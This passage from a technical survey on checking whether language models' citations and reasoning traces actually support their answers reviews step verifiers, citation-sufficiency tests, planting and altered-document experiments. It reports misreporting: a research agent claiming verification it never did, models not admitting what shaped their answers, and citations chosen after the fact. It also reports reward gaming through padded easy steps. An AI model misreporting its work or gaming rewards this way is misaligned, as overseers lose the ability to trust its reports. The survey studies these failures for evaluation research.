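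With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, ARES had an F1 of 90 on these artificial chains, compared with 49 when the same model judged each step from all the preceding ones. The gain almost disappeared on more natural reasoning. ARES scored 71 on DeltaBench, compared with 70 for the same baseline, and 64 on PRMBench, the same as a model that judged the whole chain at once. You et al. point out that errors spread less in those datasets and that the labels don't always mark the steps an error affects. The "guarantees" in the paper's title cover only sampling error, so they don't help if the verifier is wrong.

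*SymboUQ* (2026) found a similarly small effect in almost 18,000 claims about spatial layouts. Its checker normally accepts a trace's earlier claims as assumptions, so a long chain can look well supported even when it depends on a few unsupported claims. When the researchers let the checker assume only earlier claims that had already passed, the share of claims that followed from the premises barely changed (32.7% against 32.4%), but the share of contradictions rose from 7.3% to 9.5%.

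Keeping failed steps out of later premises is still worthwhile because it takes little work when each step names its premises. When a step fails, the program can mark every step that depends on it as unverified. Those later steps may be true, so the program should check them again after the model corrects the error.

### Acting on a failed step

A system can also check each step before the model writes the next one. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained a verifier based on Qwen3-8B to do this in *SAFE*. The model writes one short fact at a time, as two entities and a relation between them. If the verifier rejects a fact, it outputs an explanation of the problem and a suggested correction, and the model gets up to three more tries.

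Across five small models and three sets of questions that combine several passages, average answer accuracy was 76.7% with no checking, 75.2% when the models checked their own steps, and 85.6% with the verifier. The effect of self-checking varied widely by model, raising Llama-3.1-8B from 66.6% to 74.3% but lowering Qwen2.5-14B from 80.7% to 75.1%. Suggested corrections helped more than explanations of what was wrong.

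Some of the gain may come from training the verifier on the training sets of the same three benchmarks, since its suggestions may have passed on some of that knowledge. The test also left out questions for which the researchers' pipeline couldn't find a complete chain of evidence. Another limitation is that the format requires every entity in a step to appear in the documents, so "Holm was 41" would fail because no document contains the number 41.

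Retrying the reasoning won't fix a step that fails because a premise is missing. In a separate test, Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage and trained the verifier to write a search query when it detected the gap. Accuracy was 45% without the search and 86% with it.

The verdicts can also serve as a training signal. Pham and colleagues used reinforcement learning on three Qwen3 models, rewarding either the correct answer alone or the correct answer plus the share of steps that a trained verifier accepted. These are the results for the smallest and largest models, with Qwen3.5-27B judging the steps:

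| Model | Reward | Answer F1, Wikipedia questions | Answer F1, logic questions | Supported steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | No training | 17.7 | 50.7 | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer | 39.1 | 53.5 | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer and steps | 40.1 | 56.0 | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | No training | 53.2 | 69.7 | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer | 60.2 | 73.5 | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer and steps | 63.5 | 73.9 | 79.1% |

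Rewarding only the answer made both models more accurate but lowered the share of supported steps. Adding the step reward reversed that drop and made the answers slightly more accurate still. With both rewards, the 4-billion-parameter model's share of supported steps rose only from 77.3% to 78.7%.

The improvement in supported steps is less certain than the improvement in answers. Models from the Gemma and Qwen families labeled the reward verifier's training data and also scored the results, so the labels and scores may contain the same errors. A model can also increase its reward by adding easy steps that repeat the documents, which raises its share of supported steps without fixing the inference that matters.

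## Checking that the citations together are enough for the answer

A trace can pass every step-level check and still leave out a step, such as the one that identifies Holm as the designer of the Varn Bridge. Checking whether all the quotations together are enough to answer the question can expose a gap like this. This check also works when the developer sees only the final answer and its citations.

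### Answering from the quotations alone

The test has four steps:

1. A program collects the quotations that the model cited and drops any that don't match the documents.
2. It hides everything else, including the documents, the rest of the trace and the answer.
3. A second model gets the question and the quotations. Its instructions are to answer only from the quotations, or to reply that they aren't enough.
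4. The program compares the second model's answer with the first model's.

Step 4 doesn't need a correct answer from a dataset, so the test can run in a live system. But a mismatch doesn't always mean the citations were insufficient, because the first model may have quoted enough and then made an arithmetic mistake.

The complete set for the Varn Bridge is the two full sentences, from which the second model should get 41. If the first quotation is shortened to "The Varn Bridge … opened in May 1931" and the second is left as "Ada Holm was born in August 1889", the model should reply that the quotations don't identify the designer. It may well answer 41 anyway, because there would be little reason to quote Holm's birth date unless Holm were the designer. Adding unrelated sentences, ideally including other people's birth dates, makes that guess harder.

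*Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), a study of what models can infer from public footprints, reports that a verbatim citation established a correct answer 90% of the time for Gemini, 74% for both Mistral and Gemma 4, and 48% for Llama. As a next step, it proposes asking each question again with only the cited quotation.

A program can also look for the answer in the evidence without using a second model. Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *PANINI-DR*, do this for research agents, with a score called observed support:

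observed support = (1 / N) × Σ cᵢsᵢ

For each of N questions, cᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct, and sᵢ is 1 if every checkable part of the answer is recoverable from the evidence the agent saved. An agent that answers eight of ten questions correctly, with six of those answers recoverable, scores 0.6 because six of the ten answers meet both conditions.

String matching can't draw on memorized facts, which is an advantage, but it has trouble with calculated answers. One question from Turali and colleagues asks how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. The answer, 51, appears in neither of the dates used to calculate it, so they had to extend their scorer to handle such cases. String matching can also wrongly accept a passage that contains the right string for an unrelated reason.

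### How the second model can mislead

Like a step-level verifier, the second model may be able to answer the question without the quotations. The developer can check this by asking it the question with no quotations. If it still answers correctly, passing the main test is only weak evidence that the citations are enough. This will often happen with questions about well-known facts. Yes/no questions need several runs, because a guess is right half of the time.

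A model that fails without quotations may still have the knowledge. Joren and colleagues found that models sometimes answered correctly from insufficient contexts by filling in one missing link. In one example, a model had to name the original voice of the main character in the series that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to. The context included the facts that this is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

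A developer can test whether the second model's answer comes from the quotations by altering a fact in them. If Holm's birth month changes from August to March, the answer should change from 41 to 42. A model that still answers 41 is either getting it from somewhere else or misreading the quotations. When the answer has to be calculated, the developer has to alter one of the inputs, because the answer itself isn't in the text.

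*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) built altered passages by replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. Models in that study were supposed to abstain when they saw such a passage, but here the second model should follow it. The prompt must therefore tell the model to treat the quotations as true. Otherwise, a model that detects the false date and refuses to answer will seem to have lacked evidence. Giving the people and places unfamiliar names, in both the question and the quotations, avoids this problem.

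The second model can also get sufficient evidence wrong. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave 12 small and medium-sized open models 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 without, and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the answer was missing. These are four of the results:

| Model | Answered despite insufficient evidence | Refused despite sufficient evidence |
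|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |

None of these would be a reliable second model. The first column somewhat overstates the risk, because an unfounded answer passes the test only if it also matches the first model's answer. The refusals are a more direct problem, because each one makes a sufficient set of citations look incomplete. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a model trained specifically to judge sufficiency had a similar bias. On HotpotQA, its false-positive rate was only 6.4%, but it called 31.6% of the sufficient cases insufficient.

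A developer should therefore test the second model on sets of quotations known to be complete or incomplete. Incomplete sets are difficult to make because removing evidence can leave other signs that a set is incomplete. Suppose the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the evidence is one sentence naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another giving his birth year. Deleting the second sentence makes the set shorter, so a model could learn that short sets are insufficient. Replacing it with a sentence about the film's awards can keep the length the same, but the new sentence may share fewer words with the question.

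Chen and colleagues measured how well such clues distinguish sufficient sets from insufficient ones. They paired the two kinds of set and counted how often a clue ranked the sufficient one higher, so 0.5 is chance. On HotpotQA, a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.941, but only 0.510 after the researchers added the same 20 passages to both sets. A classifier given the passages but not the question still scored 0.743, so the added passages hid only some of the clues.

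### When the second model reasons better than the trace

The hardest problem to control for is a second model filling in something the first one left out. The test therefore shows that the answer can be reached from the quotations, but not that the first model reached it that way in its trace.

Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, base a method on this weakness. Their agent reads paragraphs one at a time and keeps lists of what it has concluded and what it still needs. When it stops, a new call to the same model receives the question and every sentence the agent read, but not the agent's conclusions or proposed answer.

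One question was who the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham, was. The agent had read that Humphrey's mother was Eleanor de Bohun and that Eleanor's sister was Mary de Bohun, but its trace contained a wrong candidate. The fresh call's answer was Mary de Bohun.

Across three sets of questions and two models, the method raised answer F1 by 8 to 33 points over an agent that answered as it read. Part of that gain probably comes from choosing paragraphs more carefully, because the lists also guide the reading. But the example shows that a trace with a broken argument can contain a good set of evidence, so a developer who wants to vouch for the reasoning still needs the step-level check.

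### Missing documents or missing citations

A set of citations can fall short because the model cited too little or because the documents never contained the answer. Giving the second model the full documents in a further run helps to separate the two:

| From the quotations | From all the documents | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Same answer | None, if the other controls pass |
| Not enough | Same answer | The citations are incomplete |
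| Not enough | Not enough | The documents are incomplete, or the second model is too weak |

In the second row, the model needs to cite more. In the third, the system needs to search again or decline to answer.

The 2024 study by Joren and colleagues is the usual starting point for judging the documents. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether a context was sufficient, without showing it a reference answer, and its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Searching the context for the correct answer matched the labels on 81%, but a live system can't use this method because it doesn't have the correct answer.

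Adding documents also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. In the citation test, a few quotations that look relevant could likewise make the second model less likely to abstain.

A model that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer to decide when to abstain, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

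Later work questions the two-way label. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a benchmark with five grades of evidence, and its own tests include questions that the context only partly covers. If someone asks how old the designer was and where they were born, the Varn Bridge documents answer only the first part. The second model should give the age and decline to give the birthplace, and the program should compare the two parts separately.

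Labels based on annotated passages can also be wrong. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) warns that a context may contain the answer even if it lacks the annotated passage. It cites an earlier finding that failed searches accounted for 50% to 74% of the questions labeled unanswerable in TyDi QA, a multilingual set of questions.

Judging sufficiency has also become much faster. Chen and colleagues built a scorer that checks whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model classifies them as sufficient together. It ranked the sufficient set above the insufficient one in 84% of pairs, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model, and took 37 milliseconds per question. A system could run it on the documents before answering and run the slower citation test afterwards.

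### Right answers with incomplete citations

*Citation Failure* isolates the second row of the table. Citations can't make a wrong answer right, so the researchers scored them only on questions the model had answered correctly. One question asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date but cites only the second document has answered correctly with incomplete evidence.

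The study covered 18 models, each working from about 20 documents per question. RepliQA and BoolQ-M need one document, MuSiQue needs a chain of two to four, and NeoQA mixes chains with questions about the time between two events. The table shows the average share of necessary documents that a model cited when its answer was right:

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
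| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6% | 100% | 74.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 98.8% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4% | 44.6% | 14.1% | 8.6% |

Most models were nearly perfect when one document was enough, and all of them did worse when the answer needed several. The scores measure the share of necessary documents that were cited, so the share of answers missing at least one is usually higher than the gap between the score and 100%. If a model cites one of two necessary documents, it scores 50%, but a reader can't verify the answer.

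When an answer depended on a chain of documents, models usually cited the document that contained the answer and often left out the earlier ones. Most models cited documents almost perfectly on BoolQ-M, where the answers are just "yes" or "no", so the omissions can't be due only to trouble citing documents that don't contain the answer's words.

More surprisingly, most models tested on NeoQA cited more of the evidence for time spans, which have to be calculated, than for chains. The researchers suggest that models favor citing a document that contains the answer, and no document contains the time span. If so, "41" may be easier to cite fully than an answer copied from the end of a chain. The comparison isn't exact, because NeoQA's questions state both events, while here a model has to discover that Holm is the designer.

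Models mostly cited too few documents on the harder questions. Citations later in the list were also less accurate, except in the GPT models. Asking for more citations would therefore recover some missing evidence but also produce more wrong citations.

The researchers tested remedies on six Llama and Qwen models. The most reliable was to combine three scores for each document: the model's own citation, its attention to the document, and a search using both the question and the answer. This combination had the highest average score for every model, with a relative gain of at least 5% over the model's own citations.

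On MuSiQue, attention added most for the document containing the answer, at least in the two larger Qwen models. Search was strongest for the earlier links in the chain, probably because it could use clues in the question. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B cited better on their own than attention or search did alone, so replacing their citations with those from either method would have made the results worse.

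Picking citations from attention worked better when the researchers masked the reasoning trace. This may be because the trace already contains the facts, so the model draws on it and attends less to the documents when writing the answer. Masking is worth testing in any system that restates facts in its trace and picks citations from attention.

The benchmark treats MuSiQue's marked paragraphs as complete evidence, but they may not be. The automatic judge used by Joren and colleagues rated 55% of MuSiQue contexts insufficient, so either the judge was too strict or some of the annotated chains have gaps. The benchmark also scores whole documents, so a model gets full credit for citing Document 1 even if its quotation leaves out the designer.

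### Reaching the answer from the whole trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ask a related question about complete traces. Their measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), first deletes the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then answers twice:

SR = 1 if answer(question, trace) = answer(trace), and 0 otherwise

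If the trace is complete, seeing the question shouldn't change the second model's answer. A trace containing Holm's birth date, the opening date and the words "Holm's age was" would probably score 1. A trace containing only "subtract the dates and adjust for the birthday" would score 0.

Deleting the answer is essential because the second model could otherwise copy it. This also applies to the quotation test if a developer includes the model's own sentences. Deleting only exact matches isn't enough, since that would remove "41" but leave "a year short of 42".

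The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only correct answers. SR fell on 17 of them. On a matrix-transformation task, for example, the model's answers improved, but its trace shrank to a vague plan without the intermediate matrices. SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Training the model on examples of good reasoning raised SR. On eight tasks where SR had been close to zero, the researchers first trained the model on reasoning traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Average SR ended below 0.1 without the traces, at 0.45 to 0.5 with two or eight of them, and at about 0.75 with 512. Using SR as an extra training reward also raised it.

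The measure is permissive, as Yu and colleagues say. Under its formula, a trace gets a full score even if a second model gives the same wrong answer both times. A trace can also raise its score by repeating the question, so the researchers made a stricter version that also deletes paraphrases of the question. The gains from using SR as a reward remained under the stricter version.

The study's tasks had no source documents, so it doesn't test citations. A trace with an invented birth date for Holm could score 1. The result is still relevant to training a system like this, because it shows that rewarding correct answers can leave a reader with less that they can check.

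### A right answer from a research agent

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the title of an essay about a 19th-century war. One clue was that the essay's author later gave seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The agent gave the correct title, *Heroes, Cowards, & Traitors: The Crimean War & its Challenge to Russian Autocracy*.

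The evidence was much weaker than the report suggested. The main agent had sent a second agent to find the historian, and the second agent reported a match with seven talks. The log contained no searches by that agent, and several of the talks weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the claim, added that it had verified the other clues too, and repeated all this in its final report.

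The quotation test could easily pass this answer if it treated the second agent's report as a source. Only text that matches an actual document should count, so the matching comes first. Even then, a second model might find the right title from two or three clues without using the talks. When a question has many conditions, each needs its own evidence. Turali and colleagues use a verifier that checks whether the evidence supports a candidate and rules out plausible alternatives.

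Many of the models that checked this log without a structured procedure found no error, and the researchers suspect that the correct answer biased them. The study covered 2,790 runs, and 36.9% of the successful ones also contained at least one error in the process. This fits the finding from GRACE that bad steps often accompany right answers.

### Clinicians' ratings of citations

In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had clinicians judge whether citations were sufficient. Their system answered questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, from records that often covered many years. Some questions needed a single lookup, and others required combining reports and laboratory values according to clinical rules.

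Two reviewers rated 96 answers, half of which agreed with the expert reference answer. The citations fully supported all 48 answers that agreed. Among the 48 that disagreed, the citations fully supported 50% of the answers to simple lookups, 62% of those to questions about events over time and 50% of those to the most complex questions.

That leaves 22 answers with insufficient citations, 18 of which had no adequate support. For 15 of those 18, the system had failed to retrieve the evidence it needed. For the other three, it had retrieved a relevant document but not used it. Most of the failures therefore required better searching, and better citing could have fixed only a few.

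The sample was chosen to include many answers that disagreed with the experts. Weighting the ratings by how often the system agreed with the experts in that run gives an estimate that the citations fully support about 89% of all its answers. The citations also fully supported 26 of the answers that disagreed with the experts, so good citations don't guarantee a correct answer, although the experts' reference was wrong or debatable in some cases.

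The perfect score for agreeing answers is harder to trust. The clinical system ran on GPT-OSS-120B, which cited only 74% of the necessary documents for its correct answers on MuSiQue. The model had far more help in the clinical system, including planned searches and a fixed answer format, and many of the clinical questions needed just one record. But the score covers only 48 answers, so the true rate of insufficient citations could be as high as 6%.

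The rating method may also have inflated the ratings. The reviewers saw the reference answer, could open each cited document in full and had access to the patient's record. Like a second model, a haematologist who already knows the right answer can fill a gap in the evidence without noticing. A stricter version would hide the reference answer, show only the cited passages and ask the reviewer to answer the question before rating the passages. The reviewers also divided the answers between them, so their agreement could not be measured.

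## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

The checks so far compare pieces of text, so they can't detect post-rationalisation. If the Varn Bridge were real and famous, a model could answer 41 from memory and still pass every check by quoting both documents in full. To find out whether a model used a source, a developer has to change the input and run the model again.

Wallat and colleagues give two testable conditions that a citation should meet if the model relied on the document. Changing the relevant fact in the document should change the answer, or at least how the model reaches it. Adding irrelevant text to the context should leave the citation unchanged, provided the answer stays the same.

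### Planting words from the answer

The planting test checks whether irrelevant text can attract a citation:

1. The model answers a question and cites its sources.
2. The researcher copies a few words from a cited statement to the end of a different passage. The passage that the model originally cited stays in the context.
3. The model answers again, and the researcher checks whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

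In the Varn Bridge example, the researcher could add "Ada Holm" to the end of Document 3, which is about a ferry terminal. If the model then cites Document 3 for the statement that Holm designed the bridge, it probably chose the document based on the name alone.

Wallat and colleagues ran this test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia.

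| Passage that received the planted words | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This is the test's highest figure for how often planted words attracted a citation, but it is easy to misread as a rate for ordinary citations. The researchers could match the old statement in only 63% to 70% of the reruns and, at least for the random passages, calculated the rate from those cases alone. The test covered one model, which wrote each answer without citations before writing a version with them, a procedure that may itself encourage post-rationalisation.

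### What a control changes

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. Each sentence of an answer had to end with exactly one citation to one of five passages. The researchers planted whichever four consecutive words in the sentence had the most letters in total.

They also added a control. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtracted that rate:

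attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The control made the most difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers selected these passages because of those citations, so the control rate was 100%. After planting, the model cited the passages somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, so planting lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. Without the control, the rate after planting would look like widespread post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the planted words, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%.

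For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate is zero by design. Taking the planted words out restores the original input, and the researchers had set the model to choose the most probable token every time, so it gives its original answer again. These cases are their main measure:

| Dataset | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) |
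| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages and RAGTruth uses web text. The rates are far below 57%, but the two studies differ in the model, the prompt, the planted words and the scoring, so it isn't clear which difference contributes most to the gap.

A citation may also move because the altered passage now seems to support the claim. In the Heath Ledger case, the words "Heath Ledger plays the" were planted in a passage that was already about the Joker. The altered passage therefore came close to stating the claim, and a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this problem but haven't checked by hand how often it arises.

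The test can also miss post-rationalisation, because a model that answers from memory and then looks carefully for the best supporting passage will keep citing the right one. The 14% figure measures how easily a few matching words can redirect a citation, so the rate at which the model cites a source it didn't use could be higher or lower.

Citations can also change by chance. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, studied answers by GPT-5.4 in which two retrieved documents supported the same fact. When they regenerated answers from identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a given document changed. They also found that rewriting a document with headings and lists instead of continuous prose increased its citations by 0.5 per answer, without increasing the total number of citations. A developer whose model samples its tokens at random should therefore rerun the unaltered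 prompt several times to see how much citations change without any planting.

### Training for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan used the test to compare Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from that model by reinforcement learning. The training mainly rewarded correct final answers. If it also taught the agents to cite the passages they used, planted words should have drawn fewer citations from them than from Qwen2.5-7B.

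None of the agents showed a detectable improvement. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3 points worse than the original model.

The result makes sense because the rewards didn't depend on which passage an agent cited. However, the researchers turned off the agents' search tools and gave every model the same five passages. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own searches.

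Both planting studies look at citations in answers. They don't test whether a model uses facts that it restates in its reasoning trace.

### How a model chooses a citation marker

Research on model internals suggests why matching words can attract citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B as it answered simple questions from one document. For example, the model might be given the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked for Uganda's capital. The prompt told the model to add "[1]" only when the document supported its answer.

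The researchers ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then used *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. If the copied part matters for citing, the model's preference for opening a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence should change:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

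Each term measures that preference in one run. A score of 1 means that copying one part into the irrelevant run fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means it had no effect.

Citing seems to require several signals at once. Disrupting one attention head could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

One of those signals was a repeated name. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the model's internal state at the second "Uganda" recorded the match. Copying that state between runs with identically worded questions could restore or break the citing behaviour.

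Van Dort and Heuss expected the model's internal representation of the answer word to be central to the citation decision, since a faithful citation should depend on how the model got the answer. It contributed but wasn't among the strongest influences. When they amplified the components they had identified, a 20% increase restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct. They conclude that the model may choose the citation marker through a process that runs alongside answering.

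This is a plausible explanation for the planting results, but the study didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so it can't show how far answering and citing overlap. The irrelevant documents were also randomly chosen sentences of the same form, which would rarely have named the right country, so the model could easily have spotted the relevant document by matching names. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital.

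### Changing a fact in the document

The altered-document test checks the answer instead of the marker. If a developer changes 1931 to 1941 in Document 1, Holm's age in the answer should become 51.

| New answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 51 | The model used the altered date |
| 52 | The model used the altered date but forgot the birthday |
| 41 | The model used memory or another document, or rejected the new date |
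| No age, but a warning that the date looks wrong | The model read the date and didn't trust it |

An answer of 51 shows that the document can determine the answer. It doesn't prove that the document determined the original answer, because memory and the document agreed in that run and the model could have used either. An answer of 41 is also ambiguous, since a model that normally relies on the document might use memory when a date looks wrong. But if the model answers 41 and still cites Document 1 for the opening date, the citation is incorrect.

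*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) gives useful rules for these changes. The new value must be of the same type as the old one, every repetition of the fact must change with it, and the edited context must support only the new answer. The reasoning trace must first change at the step that uses the altered fact. In the Varn Bridge trace, the opening date and the final age should change, while the designer and the birth date stay the same. If the trace includes the new date, 1941, but still gives Holm's age as 41, the model has copied the date without using it.

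A developer can also remove the fact from the source. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes a benchmark in which some passages have the answer deleted or made vague, with most of the other text left intact. If Document 1 said only that the bridge opened "between the wars", the model should say it can't work out Holm's exact age.

Invented people are convenient for explaining the test, but they can't show whether a model prefers a document to its memory. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built the benchmark ConFiQA from well-known facts for this purpose. They had GPT-4 write passages containing true facts, then replaced key names throughout with false ones of the same type. The benchmark has 6,000 questions in each of three sets:

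- single-fact questions with one false fact;
- questions that combine two to four facts, one of them false;
- questions that combine two to four facts, all of them false.

In one example from the last set, the passages falsely state that the English footballer Bobby Moore is a US citizen and that Željko Komšić is the US president. The question is who leads the country of which Moore is a citizen. A model that follows the passages answers Komšić, while one that relies on memory answers Charles III. A model that used the passages for Moore's citizenship but memory for the president would name the real US president, which would show where it had stopped following the passages.

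Bi and colleagues measure how often a response gives the context's answer (P_c) and how often it gives the original, real-world answer (P_o). A response doesn't count towards P_c if it rejects the context's answer or also gives the original one. They combine the two rates into a measure of reluctance to update:

M_R = P_o / (P_c + P_o)

Jin and colleagues report two similar measures on ConFiQA. *Source preference* is the model's preference for the answer the context supports. *Memorised override*, which they call "parametric override", is how often the model gives the original answer instead. The rates of 16% to 21% given earlier for Qwen3-4B are its override scores, and its source preference was 58% to 66%. A developer needs both numbers, because a model could lower its override score by refusing to answer, without using the documents more often.

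The prompt can also change the result. When Bi and colleagues changed the prompt in tests on single-fact questions, P_c rose from 24% to 58% for Qwen2-7B but fell from 36% to 33% for Llama-3-8B. These models are old, but a developer should still run the test with the finished system's prompt. A model with a low score often doesn't follow false documents, but it may still use true ones.

### Can a restated fact be decoration?

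Even if changing a document changes the answer, the model may have taken the fact directly from the document rather than from its restatement in the reasoning trace.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tested when models settle on their answers. They stopped a trace after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and compared the answers, ignoring changes that soon reversed. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed during the trace in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

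That average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Cases in which Qwen3-4B's answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% |
| Mathematics questions, mostly with numeric answers | 23.5% |

If the model would already answer 41 before quoting either document, it probably doesn't need the quotations to reach that answer. The early answer may still come from the documents, because the model can read them without restating them. The results also give some reason to expect restatements to matter more for calculations like Holm's age than for simple choices, although the study didn't test reasoning from quoted documents.

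Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the trace itself in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models 50 questions, such as who the five greatest scientists of the 20th century were. The answer to each question almost always included a particular item, such as Albert Einstein. They then began the model's trace with a sentence giving a reason to leave that item out, and let the model continue.

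Across 45,000 responses, the expected item appeared more than 99% of the time without the inserted sentence and 7% to 44% of the time with it, depending on the model and the reason given. Text in a trace can therefore change an answer. But the inserted sentences were closer to instructions than to source facts, and the questions had no single correct answer or supporting document. A model might be less likely to follow an altered date when the correct one is still in its context.

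Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had left the item out. The models acknowledged an absurd inserted reason, such as hatred of humans, in only 1% to 18% of cases, and a more reasonable one in 14% to 71%. Asking a model whether it used Document 1 therefore can't replace an experiment.

The findings from the two studies are compatible because deleting a restatement tests whether the model gives the same answer without it, while altering one tests whether its contents affect the answer. A model might still answer 41 if a quotation were deleted, but answer 51 if the date in the quotation were changed.

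### When the trace and the document disagree

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* comes closest to testing restated facts. The researchers made two versions of the evidence for each question, had a model write a trace from each, and then paired each trace with the other version of the evidence. In one case, the trace relied on an altered birthplace for the television host Jimmy Fallon, while the evidence gave the original one. The final answer showed whether the model had followed the trace or the evidence.

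They tested two ways of producing the answer. In *continuation*, the model received the evidence followed by the old trace as its own thinking, and then answered. In a *separate call*, it received the old trace and then the evidence as part of a new request. These are the results for HotpotQA questions without distracting passages:

| Model | Accuracy gained from the trace: continuation / separate call | Followed the evidence in a conflict: continuation / separate call |
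|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 / 4.7 points | 24.0% / 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 / 8.3 points | 13.6% / 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 / 3.7 points | 14.1% / 60.1% |

The trace improved accuracy by similar amounts in both setups, but the models responded to conflicts very differently in each. Deleting the trace would therefore not show which source a model follows when sources conflict. The order of the inputs explained most of the difference between setups in two of the three models. Adding distracting passages often made the model less likely to follow the evidence in the separate call.

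The results show that a trace can override a document, mostly because of the trace's conclusion. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the trace gave accuracy within 2 points of keeping all of it. The model could copy the conclusion without using any of the facts before it.

Another experiment suggests that facts can help without a conclusion. The researchers replaced the trace with a summary of the same length made from the annotated supporting facts. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the original on HotpotQA and rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points on MuSiQue. This supports restating facts, although the datasets' annotations already identified the relevant ones.

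### Testing the restatement itself

None of these studies changes only a restated fact and then lets the model draw its own conclusion. A developer could do this by stopping the model after it has quoted both Varn Bridge documents, before it works out the age. The developer would then change the date in the document, the quotation or both, and let the model continue:

| Opening date in Document 1 | Opening date in the quotation | Answer if it follows the document | Answer if it follows the quotation |
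|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 1931 | 41 | 41 |
| 1941 | 1931 | 51 | 41 |
| 1931 | 1941 | 41 | 51 |
| 1941 | 1941 | 51 | 51 |

The middle two rows show which text determines the answer. The other rows check that the model can do the calculation. With a real bridge, an answer of 41 in the last row would suggest that the model is relying on memory. The trace must stop before any age appears, or the model might copy that number.

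A developer who can't edit the reasoning trace can put the quotations in the visible output and pass them to the model in a second request. The test result would apply only to that setup, because how the model receives the trace can change which source it follows.

If the answer is based on the quotation, a copying error can change the answer, so a program should check the quotation before the model continues. If the answer is based on the document instead, the quotation can still help a reader check the answer, but it isn't evidence of how the model reached it.

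## Training a model to restate evidence as it reasons

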